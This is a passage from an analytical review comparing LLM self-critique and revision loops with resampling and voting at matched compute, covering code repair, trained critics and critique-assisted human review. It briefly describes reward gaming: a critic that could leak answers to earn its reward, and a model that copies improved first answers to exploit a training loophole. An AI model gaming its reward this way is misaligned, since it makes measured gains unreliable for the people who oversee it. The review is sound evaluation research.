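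Voting might have achieved about the same 6.7-point gain on MATH. In Mirzaei's experiment, voting with Self-Refine's token budget scored 5 to 10 points above one sampled answer on MATH500, though his models were mostly smaller, so this is only a rough guide. CorrectBench's table of token use on MATH omits Self-Refine but includes Chain-of-Verification, which used 2.6 times as many tokens as the plain prompt and scored 75.0% compared with 68.5%. The fair comparison would have been with a vote over two or three plain answers.

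CorrectBench's largest gain is on GPQA, where Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Two of the Qwen2.5 models scored below 10% with the plain prompt. Scores this far below chance suggest that the scoring program failed to parse many answers, or that the models were not given the options. As with Gemma 4, revision may have fixed the answers' format more than their content.

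The scoring looks doubtful elsewhere too. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scores 63% on GSM8K with a plain prompt, far below the 82% of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Reflexion without outside tools is 10 points worse than the plain prompt on MATH in the main results, but 4 points better in the cost table.

Tie and colleagues also measured repair and damage rates for Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they describe the correction as effective. The break-even calculation below is less encouraging. They started with answers from several models, so the calculation assumes that the rates would also hold for Claude's own answers.

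| Dataset | Claude's first accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Predicted accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 81.5% |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 88.5% |
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 51.1% |

On AQUA and HotpotQA, revision would correct a third to a half of the errors but leave accuracy almost unchanged, because Claude starts with many right answers and revision would make some of them wrong. Only GPQA shows a large gain, and its low starting score is the least certain of the starting scores.

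The reasoning models in CorrectBench gained little. Tie and colleagues found only marginal improvements and longer running times for DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model. They attribute the small gains to the checking the model already does while answering. This agrees with what Wang, Zhu and colleagues found for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

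## What happens on tasks with no single correct answer?

Majority voting doesn't work for essays, plans and research ideas, because no two answers will match. The usual alternative is best-of-n with a person or a language model as the judge. Using a model as the judge takes additional compute. If it rates each attempt in a separate call, four attempts take eight calls, one more than a loop with three rounds of critique and rewriting.

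### How a judge can favour either side

These tasks have no answer key, so a judge usually has to score the final outputs as well. If the same judge also picks the best output, best-of-n gets an inflated score. Suppose a model writes three equally good essays and the judge's scores differ only through random error, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 0.85 points above the mean of the three, so best-of-3 will appear to improve the essays by that much. A second judge who scored the chosen essay independently would, on average, find no improvement.

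Real attempts do differ in quality, so part of the gain is usually genuine. If two judges' scores are roughly normally distributed and equally spread, then

$$G_{\text{second}} = \rho\, G_{\text{first}},$$

where $G_{\text{first}}$ is the gain over an average attempt according to the judge who selected, $G_{\text{second}}$ is the gain according to the other judge, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores on attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the apparent gain survives.

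The loop's score can be inflated too, if its critic and the judge share preferences. For example, if both favor long, detailed answers, each round of critique and revision adds detail and raises the judge's score, whether or not a reader would find the answer better. Best-of-n also benefits from this preference, but it can only return the longest attempt the model wrote, while the loop can keep adding. Exposing the problem requires raters who don't share the critic's criteria, because a second judge with the same preference would also reward the added length.

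### One refined output against four samples

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested whether their loop did better because of refinement or just because it generated more outputs. They had ChatGPT write four samples without feedback, and human raters preferred a single refined output to all four.

This test was demanding in one respect, because the refined output had to beat every sample, as if the baseline had a selector that always picked the raters' favorite. If refinement had made no difference, the refined output would have been the best of the five only about a fifth of the time.

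However, Madaan and colleagues did not match the compute. Their loop ran for up to four rounds, which takes nine calls, and each rewrite took all the earlier drafts and critiques as input. The samples took four calls. A loop that stopped early would have used fewer calls, but they report neither calls nor tokens for this test. Nine calls could have produced nine samples, the best of which would be harder to beat than the best of four.

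Another weakness is that the authors themselves rated the texts in the paper's comparisons with a single output, on 150 examples per task, and may also have done the rating in the four-sample test. They didn't know which method had produced which text, but they describe the refined dialogue replies as generally more elaborate, so they could probably have guessed some of the time.

The dialogue task also shows how closely a critic and a judge can overlap. The critic scored each reply on ten qualities, such as relevance and interest, and the loop returned the revised reply with the highest total. An automatic judge then compared that reply with the original on the same ten qualities. In the GPT-3.5 run, the same model may have been writer, critic and judge. (The description of the dialogue task names GPT-3.5 as the judge, while the main text names GPT-4.)

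The automatic judge preferred GPT-3.5's refined reply 63.6% of the time. Human raters preferred the refined reply in 36% of cases and the original in 23%, and rated the rest equal. Excluding ties, they preferred the refined reply 61% of the time, so the automatic judge favored it about as often as they did. But the human raters had also been shown the ten qualities, so we can't tell from their ratings what readers without the list would have preferred.

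This loop picks its highest-scoring revision, which amounts to a small best-of-n step. Some of its gain may come from that choice, since a later revision can be worse than an earlier one. In an acronym task, for example, the critic gave four successive versions 11, 17, 12 and 17 points out of 25. A fair baseline would let the same critic choose among fresh attempts.

Another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence that the content of a critique matters. Madaan and colleagues replaced specific critiques with generic ones, such as a request to make the code more efficient, so the model still revised its work but had less guidance. On rewriting positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa, the loop's score fell from 43.2% to 31.2%, a drop larger than the margin of error of about four points. The drops on speeding up programs (27.5% to 26.0%) and inventing acronyms (56.4% to 54.0%)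 were well within their margins of error. The review result suggests that specific advice can add something that extra rounds alone do not, at least as scored by the automatic judge. It doesn't show whether the advice helps more than fresh attempts would.

### Research ideas at equal numbers of calls

*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a loop with best-of-n at about the same number of calls. In the benchmark, a model receives the name of a narrow research field, searches the literature and writes one hypothesis of 80 to 150 words. Three judge models read related papers that a program has retrieved, then score the hypothesis from 1 to 10 on originality, feasibility, clarity, impact and specificity. For each quality, the program drops the highest of the three scores and averages the other two. Originality has the most weight in the total.

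They call their loop Scientific World Modeling, but it works by critique and revision:

1. The model searches the literature and drafts a hypothesis.
2. A planner sets up two to four expert reviewers for that hypothesis. Each reviews the draft, sometimes after looking up earlier work.
3. A novelty reviewer names the core idea, which later edits must not weaken, and a feasibility reviewer proposes a repair.
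4. A fixed rule tells the model to search further, revise or accept the draft.

The loop's reviewers can consult papers, so their critiques can draw on information from outside the model. But the model can search the same literature in the plain attempts, and the reviewers don't see the judges' scores, so the loop has no equivalent of an answer key.

A plain attempt took about seven calls and the loop about 21, so Mo and colleagues compared the loop with the best of three plain attempts. The comparison covered 173 combinations of model and field, using two Qwen3.5 and two DeepSeek-V4 models with reasoning mode switched off.

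| Procedure | Calls, approximately | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 7 | 5.31 |
| Critique-and-revise loop | 21 | 5.55 |
| Best of three plain attempts | 21 | 6.10 |

The loop gained about 0.24 points over a single attempt (95% interval 0.03 to 0.46), but the gain was not significant after correction for testing three versions of the loop. Best-of-3 beat the loop by 0.55 points (interval 0.37 to 0.73). Best-of-3 was clearly ahead with three of the models and level with the loop on the smallest, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

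Mo and colleagues warn that they chose the best of the three attempts by the same score that they then reported. They treat 6.10 as an upper bound on what the extra compute could achieve, because someone using the model would not have these judges to choose for them. The chosen attempt beat the single attempt in 64% of cases, close to the two thirds that luck alone would produce if the single attempt was one of the three.

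Best-of-3 gained 0.79 points over one attempt, as scored by the judges who selected it. By the formula above, that gain would shrink to the loop's 0.24 under a separate panel only if the correlation between the two panels were as low as about 0.31. Mo and colleagues didn't measure this correlation for repeated attempts by one model at the same field. In a preliminary study, their judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 77% of 100 pairs of computer-science hypotheses, and on 96% of the 27 pairs with a large difference in score. Three attempts by one model may be closer in quality than those pairs, and so harder to rank. Even so, a correlation of 0.31 is low enough that best-of-3 would probably stay ahead under a separate panel, though by less than 0.55 points.

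The compute is not fully matched either. The count of 21 calls leaves out the retrieval of related papers and the nine calls that three judges make to score three attempts. A usable version of this baseline would therefore take about 30 calls, unless its selector needed fewer. The comparison also doesn't count tokens.

The loop also had an advantage, because its reviewers looked for weaknesses in the same five qualities that the judges scored, but it still gained little. The study is therefore better evidence that this loop uses its extra calls poorly than of how far best-of-3 would lead in practice.

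The average gain was small, but the effect varied by model. The loop raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 0.61 points, but it changed the two DeepSeek models' scores by only +0.14 and −0.06. Mo and colleagues suggest that stronger models may already check novelty and feasibility without the loop. They found such checks when they reran the stronger DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on, but that mode was off in the loop experiments, so this is only a possible explanation.

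### Essays and legal questions with a checklist

A judge's score is easier to interpret if it rests on specific requirements. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 1,000 problems a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. For an essay question, one criterion might be whether the answer identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 checks each answer, which passes only if it meets every criterion. This standard is strict, since an answer with a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would pass only 35% of the time.

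The model answers once and can then revise up to four times. In the unguided test, it gets no feedback and decides whether to revise or stop. There is no separate critique call, so the model must do any critique while revising. In the guided test, the model is told after each answer which criteria it failed.

| Model | First answer | After unguided revision | After guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
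| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, no model in the main results gained more than 2.6 points, and many got slightly worse. Nearly half of the problems are in mathematics or statistics, and about a third are in law, the humanities or the social sciences, so these averages don't describe free-form writing alone.

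Some models did better on law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, or about 11 and 7 more passing answers on the 142 problems. GPT-5 revised poorly in law and better in mathematics and statistics. Unguided revision may therefore help some models with legal essays, but the evidence comes from few answers.

The main results compare each model only with its own first answer, with no best-of-n or other resampling baseline. The right number of fresh attempts for such a baseline isn't obvious, because a revision can use much less compute than a first answer. DeepSeek-R1 used about 70% fewer reasoning tokens after the first turn. If all four of its revisions were that short, together they would use only slightly more reasoning tokens than one first answer, and the fair comparison would be with the better of two fresh attempts rather than the best of five.

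The guided results are far higher, but the guidance tells the model what its answer is missing from the same checklist used to score it. Lee and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test, in which the model saw the whole checklist when revising but wasn't told which criteria it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision, and Llama-3.1-70B's rose from 4.7% to 45.0%. Three further revisions added only about five points for Gemini and three for Llama.

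Lee and colleagues conclude that these models can make corrections but struggle to identify what needs correcting. An equally good explanation is that the first prompt left out most of the requirements, as it did in Self-Refine's word-inclusion task. To separate the benefit of revising from that of knowing the criteria, an experimenter would have to give the model the checklist before its first answer.

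## Does feedback from tests, stronger critics or people make revision worth its cost?

A failed software test gives a model information that it can't get by rereading its own work. But the same tests can also select among fresh attempts, so revision can beat fresh attempts at equal compute only if a failure gives the model more information than the fact that the program failed.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

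Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. Their procedure grows a tree of programs, explanations and repairs for each problem:

1. The model writes $n_p$ programs from the problem description, and a computer runs them on the tests. If any program passes every test, the search stops.
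2. For each failed program, the model receives the error message, which may include an input that produced the wrong output. It explains the fault and writes a repaired program. It does this $n_{fr}$ times, independently.
3. The computer runs the repaired programs on the same tests, and the problem counts as solved if any of them passes.

A full tree contains $n_p + n_p n_{fr}$ programs. The baseline samples the same number of fresh programs and runs the same tests on them, so its score is pass@k. The model writes each explanation and repair in one call, so both methods make the same number of calls.

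The experiment used 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems. With ten first programs and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. If the fresh programs solved 60% of the problems, the first programs and their repairs would together solve 63%. With two first programs and ten repairs of each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs.

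Olausson and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the first programs. Repair works best on a program that is already close to correct, and ten first programs are more likely than two to include one. Ten repairs of the same program may all keep the same bad approach.

GPT-4 solved at most 8% more problems on APPS by repairing programs than by writing fresh ones, and Code Llama solved at most 10% more on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained at most 3% on HumanEval, where it already solved most problems, and very little on APPS. With small budgets, every model gained little or nothing.

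Repair helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more on harder problems, as uneven difficulty predicts. The relative gain for GPT-3.5 reached 34% at competition level. But Code Llama gained less on harder problems, perhaps because it rarely solved them even with repair. Only 0.1% of its repairs passed at competition level.

Measuring compute by the number of programs leaves out the tokens spent on explanations. When Olausson and colleagues counted all generated tokens instead, the overall pattern held. When they generated programs one at a time and stopped at the first success, repair looked somewhat less useful, especially where fresh programs already passed often. Neither count includes the failed program and error message that the model has to read before each repair, and a 5% lead is small enough that including them could erase it.

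### What a better explanation is worth

A poor explanation of a program's faults can make the program seem beyond repair when it isn't. To test this, Olausson and colleagues had a stronger model explain the faults and the weaker model write the repairs.

| Model writing the repairs | Benchmark | Who explains the fault | Repairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | GPT-3.5 | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | APPS | GPT-4 | 11.5% |
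| Code Llama | HumanEval | Code Llama | 9.1% |
| Code Llama | HumanEval | GPT-3.5 | 20.1% |
| Code Llama | HumanEval | GPT-4 | 39.3% |

With feedback from a stronger critic, the weaker models' repairs beat both their unaided repairs and the same number of fresh programs at every budget. The models could evidently fix many faults they could not diagnose.

That comparison does not equalize spending, because a stronger critic usually costs more per token. Suppose a program takes 200 tokens, an explanation takes 100, and the stronger model costs ten times as much per token. Ignoring input, ten first programs with one explanation and one repair each would cost as much as 70 fresh programs from the weaker model, not 20. The stronger model could also write programs itself, so the loop should also be compared with spending the same amount on fresh programs from that model.

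People gave even better explanations. Sixteen participants, nearly all graduate students, explained the faults in 40 incorrect GPT-4 programs. Two people explained each program, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of these repairs, 52.6% passed, compared with 33.3% when GPT-4 worked from its own explanations. On competition problems, 14.7% passed with human explanations and 3.7% with GPT-4's own.

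The gain is unlikely to be chance, though the 2,000 repairs on each side are far from independent. For 59 of GPT-4's 80 explanations, either all 25 repairs passed or none did. The 40 programs also came from just 20 problems, so it is safer to compare results by problem. Human explanations led to more passing repairs than GPT-4's on 14 problems, fewer on two and the same number on four.

The human explanations were accurate more often. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations obviously wrong, but only 7 of the human ones. People also suggested large changes to a program more often, and sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. However, the participants had seen two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so these results show how well people do with a model's help.

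The budget doesn't count the participants' time. They had about an hour for five programs, or 12 minutes each, but nobody recorded how long they took. Twelve minutes of a programmer's pay could buy many fresh programs. The experiment shows that GPT-4 was able to use good advice, but it doesn't compare the advice with fresh attempts at the same cost.

### Critics trained on the revisions they produce

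Later work tries to get better advice without a larger model or a person, by training a critic on what happens after the model follows its advice. (Training the model that revises is a separate matter.)

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic by rewarding it whenever the program revised with its feedback passed the tests. The tests were available only in training, so afterwards the critic had to find faults by reading the code. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% with one program and 8.36% after revising it using its own criticism. With the trained critic, it solved 11.76% after one round of revision and 15.15% after three.

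One round with the trained critic repaired programs on 4.73% of all problems and spoiled them on 0.85%. The repair rate was therefore 5.1% of initially wrong programs, and the damage rate was 10.8% of initially correct ones. An earlier version of the critic, trained only to imitate good critiques, repaired 3.52% of all programs and spoiled 3.03%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from doing less damage. *Critique-RL* (2025) similarly found that critics rewarded based only on the revisions learned to protect right answers but hardly improved at getting wrong ones fixed.

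These gains are measured against a single program, while three rounds of critique and revision take seven calls. Xie and colleagues compare critique with best-of-n in a simulation, and critique does better. But the simulation assumes a repair rate of 15% for a weak critic and 30% for a strong one, well above their real critic's 5.1%, and it counts only the programs, not the critiques. An equal-compute test could have the trained critic choose among seven fresh programs and count the compute it uses to read them.

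Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, report figures for voting alongside revision. They rewarded a critic for judging solutions correctly and for the share of wrong solutions that the model then corrected. They trained one critic for Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, and another for a reasoning model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Each critic started from the model it would later advise.

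| Model and benchmark | One answer | One critique and rewrite | Vote over 8 | Largest vote | Vote over 8, filtered by the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 21.2% | 19.2% | 23.3% (64 answers) | 21.5% |
| Ordinary, AIME 2024 | 13.7% | 23.0% | 16.5% | 16.6% (64) | 21.4% |
| Ordinary, OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 55.7% | 52.2% | 53.6% (16) | 57.3% |
| Reasoning, AIME 2025 | 49.1% | 56.3% | 61.6% | 62.0% (64) | 65.2% |
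| Reasoning, AIME 2024 | 67.6% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.1% (64) | 80.4% |
| Reasoning, OlympiadBench | 77.7% | 80.3% | 82.7% | 83.3% (16) | 83.9% |

For the ordinary model, one critique and rewrite beat a vote over eight answers on all three benchmarks. Tang and colleagues did not match the compute of the two methods, but the critique and rewrite probably used less. This method produced two solutions and one critique, so it generated fewer tokens than the vote unless the critique was longer than six solutions. On AIME 2024, it also beat a vote over 64 answers, which would have used more tokens unless the critique was at least as long as 62 solutions.

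The critic had an advantage because it was trained on mathematics problems with known answers and the answering model was not. The last column shows voting with the same help, after solutions that the critic rejects are dropped. For the ordinary model, this filtered vote did about as well as one revision but took 16 calls instead of three. Revision may therefore be the more efficient way to use a trained critic with this model.

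With the reasoning model, the plain vote over eight solutions was clearly better on all three benchmarks, by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Whether revision wins at equal compute here depends on how long the critiques were. If a critique was about as long as a solution, the fair comparison is with a vote over three solutions.

A critic rewarded for correct rewrites can earn the reward by solving the problem itself and including the answer in its critique. For the first stage of training, Tang and colleagues removed critiques that risked giving away the solution, but the later stage still rewards them. A critic that gives away answers would raise accuracy, but the gain would not be evidence that pointing out faults helps.

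A critic can also judge well and advise badly. Before the reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues' critic for the ordinary model judged 80.6% of its AIME 2025 solutions correctly, yet revision raised accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. (The judging score is less impressive than it looks. If every solution counted equally, a critic that rejected them all would have scored 85.6%.)

### A critic that knows which faults the tests missed

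Feedback can be more specific than an error message. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, studied a loop that uses mutation testing to improve software tests. In this method, a tool plants small defects, called mutants, in a working program. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on the altered program. Surviving mutants show which faults the tests would miss.

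Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first set of tests. A critic then received the surviving mutants and wrote more tests to kill them, for up to four rounds. The critic could add tests but not remove any, so the damage rate was zero by design.

Otterson published the design and analysis plan for the second of his two experiments before running it. In the first, each version of the procedure started from its own set of tests, so a critic could seem to help only because its version had started from better tests. Five starting sets for one program killed from 29 to 45 of 69 mutants. The second experiment therefore continued from the same starting set with and without a critic, using five starting sets for each of four Python programs.

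When Claude Sonnet 5 was also the critic, the added tests killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants (bootstrap interval 59% to 94%). Averages for individual programs ranged from 50% to 99%.

Both versions had the same first tests, surviving mutants and stopping rules, but the version with a critic used more compute because it ran extra rounds after the other stopped. The 78% therefore measures what those extra rounds achieved, and writing more tests from scratch might have killed many of the same mutants.

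Otterson's cost records allow a rough estimate of that missing baseline. The 20 first sets of tests cost $2.20 and Claude's critic rounds cost $11.14, so each run of the critic cost about as much as five fresh sets. Fresh sets need no selector, because they can all be used together and adding one can't undo a kill. For the program with 69 mutants, a fresh set killed about 51% of them on average. If each set's kills were independent, five more sets would kill about 97% of the survivors, compared with the critic's 77%. But some mutants are harder to kill than others, so the true figure is lower, and either method could kill more.

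The estimate favours critique more clearly for a second critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. On the same program, this critic killed about 97% of the survivors, while one more set would kill at most about half if hard mutants tend to escape every set. It also wrote much shorter output, and all its rounds together cost $2.01, slightly less than one more first set per run, so a better critic does not always cost more.

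The critic had unusually good information because it was shown the exact defects that later determined its score, much as the models in REFINEBENCH were told which criteria they had failed. A stricter experiment would show the mutants to the model before it wrote its first tests, and score the final tests on defects not shown to either method. Otterson's sample is also small and includes two of his own projects. He discloses that an AI assistant drafted the paper from his experimental records.

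In his first experiment, a cap on output length distorted the comparison between critics by cutting off Claude's longer replies. The cap accounted for almost all of the OpenAI critic's apparent advantage (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). After he raised the cap and reran the affected parts, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.0625).

### Better answers and better review

All these experiments measure whether critique leads to a better answer or a better set of tests, not whether it helps a person find faults. A single study tested both with the same family of models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise part of a text, criticise summaries and revise them. They compared several ways of improving a summary:

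- sample eight fresh summaries and keep the one the model rates least likely to contain flaws;
- sample several critiques of one summary, keep the one the model rates most helpful, and revise the summary in its light;
- revise one summary eight times without a critique, and keep the best revision by the model's own rating.

For the largest models, revision with a selected critique did about as well as best-of-8, which Saunders and colleagues describe as using roughly equal compute. Keeping the best of eight revisions made without a critique was possibly better than both. The results were noisy, but the researchers concluded that critiques "may not be competitive if controlling for compute". Smaller models gained little or nothing from revising.

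Critiques from the same project helped people find flaws in summaries. The researchers had some labelers write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Other labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers, so the assisted labelers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

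A critique can point a reviewer to a passage worth checking even if the model can't write a good replacement. So if revision does worse than resampling, that is evidence against using critique to improve the model's answer, but not against using it to help a reviewer.

Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flawed answers without being able to explain the flaws. Best-of-n can use that ability directly because it needs only a rating, whereas revision with a critique depends on what the model can put into words. This may be one reason for resampling's good results. The gap between recognising and explaining flaws also limits how much critiques can help human reviewers.

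If revision loses to fresh attempts because the critic misses errors, the critic may also be of little use to human reviewers. In experiments by Wang, Jain and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted most of its own wrong answers, so its verdicts would have given a reviewer little help. A low repair rate alone doesn't show whether the critic missed the error or the model failed to fix it, so someone has to read the critiques to find out.

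In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors working alone, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

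CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone. A test of rewriting would not have shown this benefit to the reviewers.

McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to recheck ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

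Part of the difference between 24% and 6% may arise because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which probably contained more problems than average. To separate the benefit of choosing which answers to review from the benefit of explaining what is wrong with them, a second group would have to review the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques.

### A matched test for reviewers

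Human time is the main resource that review uses, so a matched test must hold it equal first. One group would review answers with critiques and another without, both for the same number of minutes, including any time spent reading critiques and dismissing false ones. The answers should contain faults known to the experimenters in advance, and the score should count both the faults found and any reports of faults that don't exist.

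The critiques were worth roughly a second labeler's time, or somewhat more. Labelers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, and took about as long either way. If two labelers worked independently without critiques, at least one would find the flaw in $1 - 0.73^2$, or 47%, of cases. The real figure is probably lower, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

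The group without critiques should also get the same amount of compute, used in another way. For example, reviewers could see several fresh answers beside the one they are checking, since disagreement among the answers may reveal a doubtful claim. This baseline would show whether written critiques help reviewers more than extra samples at equal compute.

A reviewer's time also limits how many criticisms are worth showing. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims included more real bugs but also more invented ones. CriticGPT's usual setting produced about four comments per answer. If each takes five minutes to check, the reviewer spends about 20 minutes of a 50-minute review on them. The comments are worth showing only if they reveal more problems than the reviewer would have found alone in that time.

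## Can trained revision or a mix of revision and sampling beat sampling alone?

A procedure can sample several answers, revise each one, and then vote or pick the best. If a fresh attempt costs $c_0$ and a revision costs $c_r$, a budget $C$ pays for

$$k = \frac{C}{c_0 + R\,c_r}$$

answers with $R$ revisions each. With 32 calls of equal cost, the options run from 32 unrevised answers, through 16 answers revised once, to one answer revised 31 times. More revision means fewer answers to choose from, so a mix beats plain sampling only if revision improves the answers enough to make up for that.

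### How the best split depends on difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested such splits with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark. They trained the model to revise, using examples in which a right answer followed up to four wrong ones. The model then wrote chains of answers, seeing up to four earlier answers each time but no written critique. A second trained model, the verifier, picked the best answer within each chain and then across the chains.

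The verifier mattered because the reviser turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. The reviser's training examples had only wrong answers before the final one. A verifier that chooses from every answer in the chain can recover a right answer that a later revision made wrong.

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by how often the model got them right. One long chain of revisions worked best on the easiest questions, and a mix of chains and parallel attempts worked best on harder ones. Their explanation is that an answer to an easy question is often nearly right and needs only small corrections, whereas a hard question may need a different approach. The arithmetic of uneven difficulty instead favoured revising answers to hard questions, but it assumed that the repair rate stays the same as questions get harder.

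With the best split between revisions and fresh attempts for each difficulty level, they could match best-of-n with as few as a quarter of the answers, such as 64 instead of 256. That count excludes the 2,048 answers per question they used to estimate difficulty. It also treats a revision as equal to a fresh attempt, although the model processes more tokens for a revision. If a question takes 100 tokens and a solution 300, the model processes 1,600 tokens for a revision with four earlier answers in its prompt and 400 for a fresh attempt. Without caching, this difference alone could cancel out the benefit of needing fewer answers on questions where long chains of revisions work best.

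### Training a model to improve its second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single model to answer and then correct itself. Their method, SCoRe, lets the model write both attempts and rewards it when they match the known answer. Simple rewards have a loophole, because a model can score well by improving its first answer and then copying it. SCoRe closes the loophole in two stages:

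1. The first stage rewards the second attempt and penalises the model for changing how it writes the first. The model has to learn to correct the kind of answer it already gives.
2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A repair earns $\alpha$, a spoiled answer loses $\alpha$, and a copy earns no bonus.

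Before SCoRe training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The share of all questions on which revision corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%, while the share on which it made a correct answer wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Nearly all of the improvement in the revision step therefore came from making fewer correct answers wrong, as with the trained code critic of Xie and colleagues.

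Kumar and colleagues also compared two ways to spend 32 solutions per question. Sampling all 32 in parallel and voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 and revising each one once raised it by 10.5. Revision was clearly better at an equal number of solutions, but the comparison did not match total tokens. A further baseline would be a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on first attempts alone, since better first answers also improve voting.

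### Checking and correcting before the vote

The reviser and verifier of Snell and colleagues each need training data for the task. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) consider that too expensive for most uses, so *SETS* relies on prompts instead. It samples $m$ answers and has the model check each one. If the model finds an answer wrong, it writes a new one with all its earlier answers and checks in view. It repeats this until it accepts an answer or has made $n$ corrections. *SETS* then takes a vote over the $m$ final answers.

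The main results are plots of accuracy against output tokens. For each budget, Chen and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the test questions themselves. This favours SETS, which had up to 500 combinations of $m$ and $n$ to choose from, while voting had 100 sample sizes. They also report results at fixed settings, which avoid this problem if those settings weren't chosen by their test scores. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro with 20 samples and up to three corrections each.

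| Task | Vote over 100 | Vote over 50, rejected answers dropped | SETS | Output tokens, SETS relative to vote over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | 49.9% | 60.6% | 68.5% | 1.37 |
| Planning meetings | 48.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 1.11 |
| MATH500 | 87.8% | 88.7% | 89.3% | 0.54 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 32.2% | 28.3% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| LiveBench reasoning puzzles | 52.2% | 58.7% | 60.7% | 0.66 |
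| Predicting a program's test output | 54.3% | 64.9% | 77.8% | 1.25 |

SETS scored higher than voting on all six tasks and used fewer tokens on three of them. Its lead on AIME is less than one problem out of 60. The third column shows the results of filtering a vote with the model's checks, without any rewriting. On the LiveBench puzzles, this filtering accounts for 6.5 of the 8.5 points that SETS gained over voting, so most of the benefit there came from recognising wrong answers rather than correcting them. However, SETS used fewer tokens than the filtered vote on those puzzles.

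Trip planning suits this method because a plan is easy to check against a list of constraints. The model caught 94% of its wrong plans, and 97.5% of the plans it rejected were wrong. On MATH500 the figures were 62% and 68%. Voting also works poorly for plans, because two plans count as the same answer only if they match exactly.

The large gain on test outputs probably came from step-by-step reasoning, which the correction prompt asked for. The ordinary attempts averaged only about 165 tokens, too few for much reasoning. Nova Micro's jump on MATH500 is weak evidence that revision helps, for the same reason. On test outputs, two newer Gemini models that reason before answering scored about 94–95% at the first attempt, and two rounds of correction added about one point or less.

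A single chain of untrained Self-Refine also did surprisingly well on MATH500, scoring 87.8% with about 1,400 output tokens. A vote over 100 attempts got the same score with 47,000. A single answer scored 83.2%, and the chain used about as many tokens as three attempts, so it may well have beaten a three-attempt vote. This is a better result for untrained Self-Refine than Mirzaei found with small Qwen models. However, Chen and colleagues report that the chain's accuracy and token count did not vary at all over three repeats at temperature 0.7, which is very unlikely if the runs were independent. On AIME, a single chain scored no better than a single answer.

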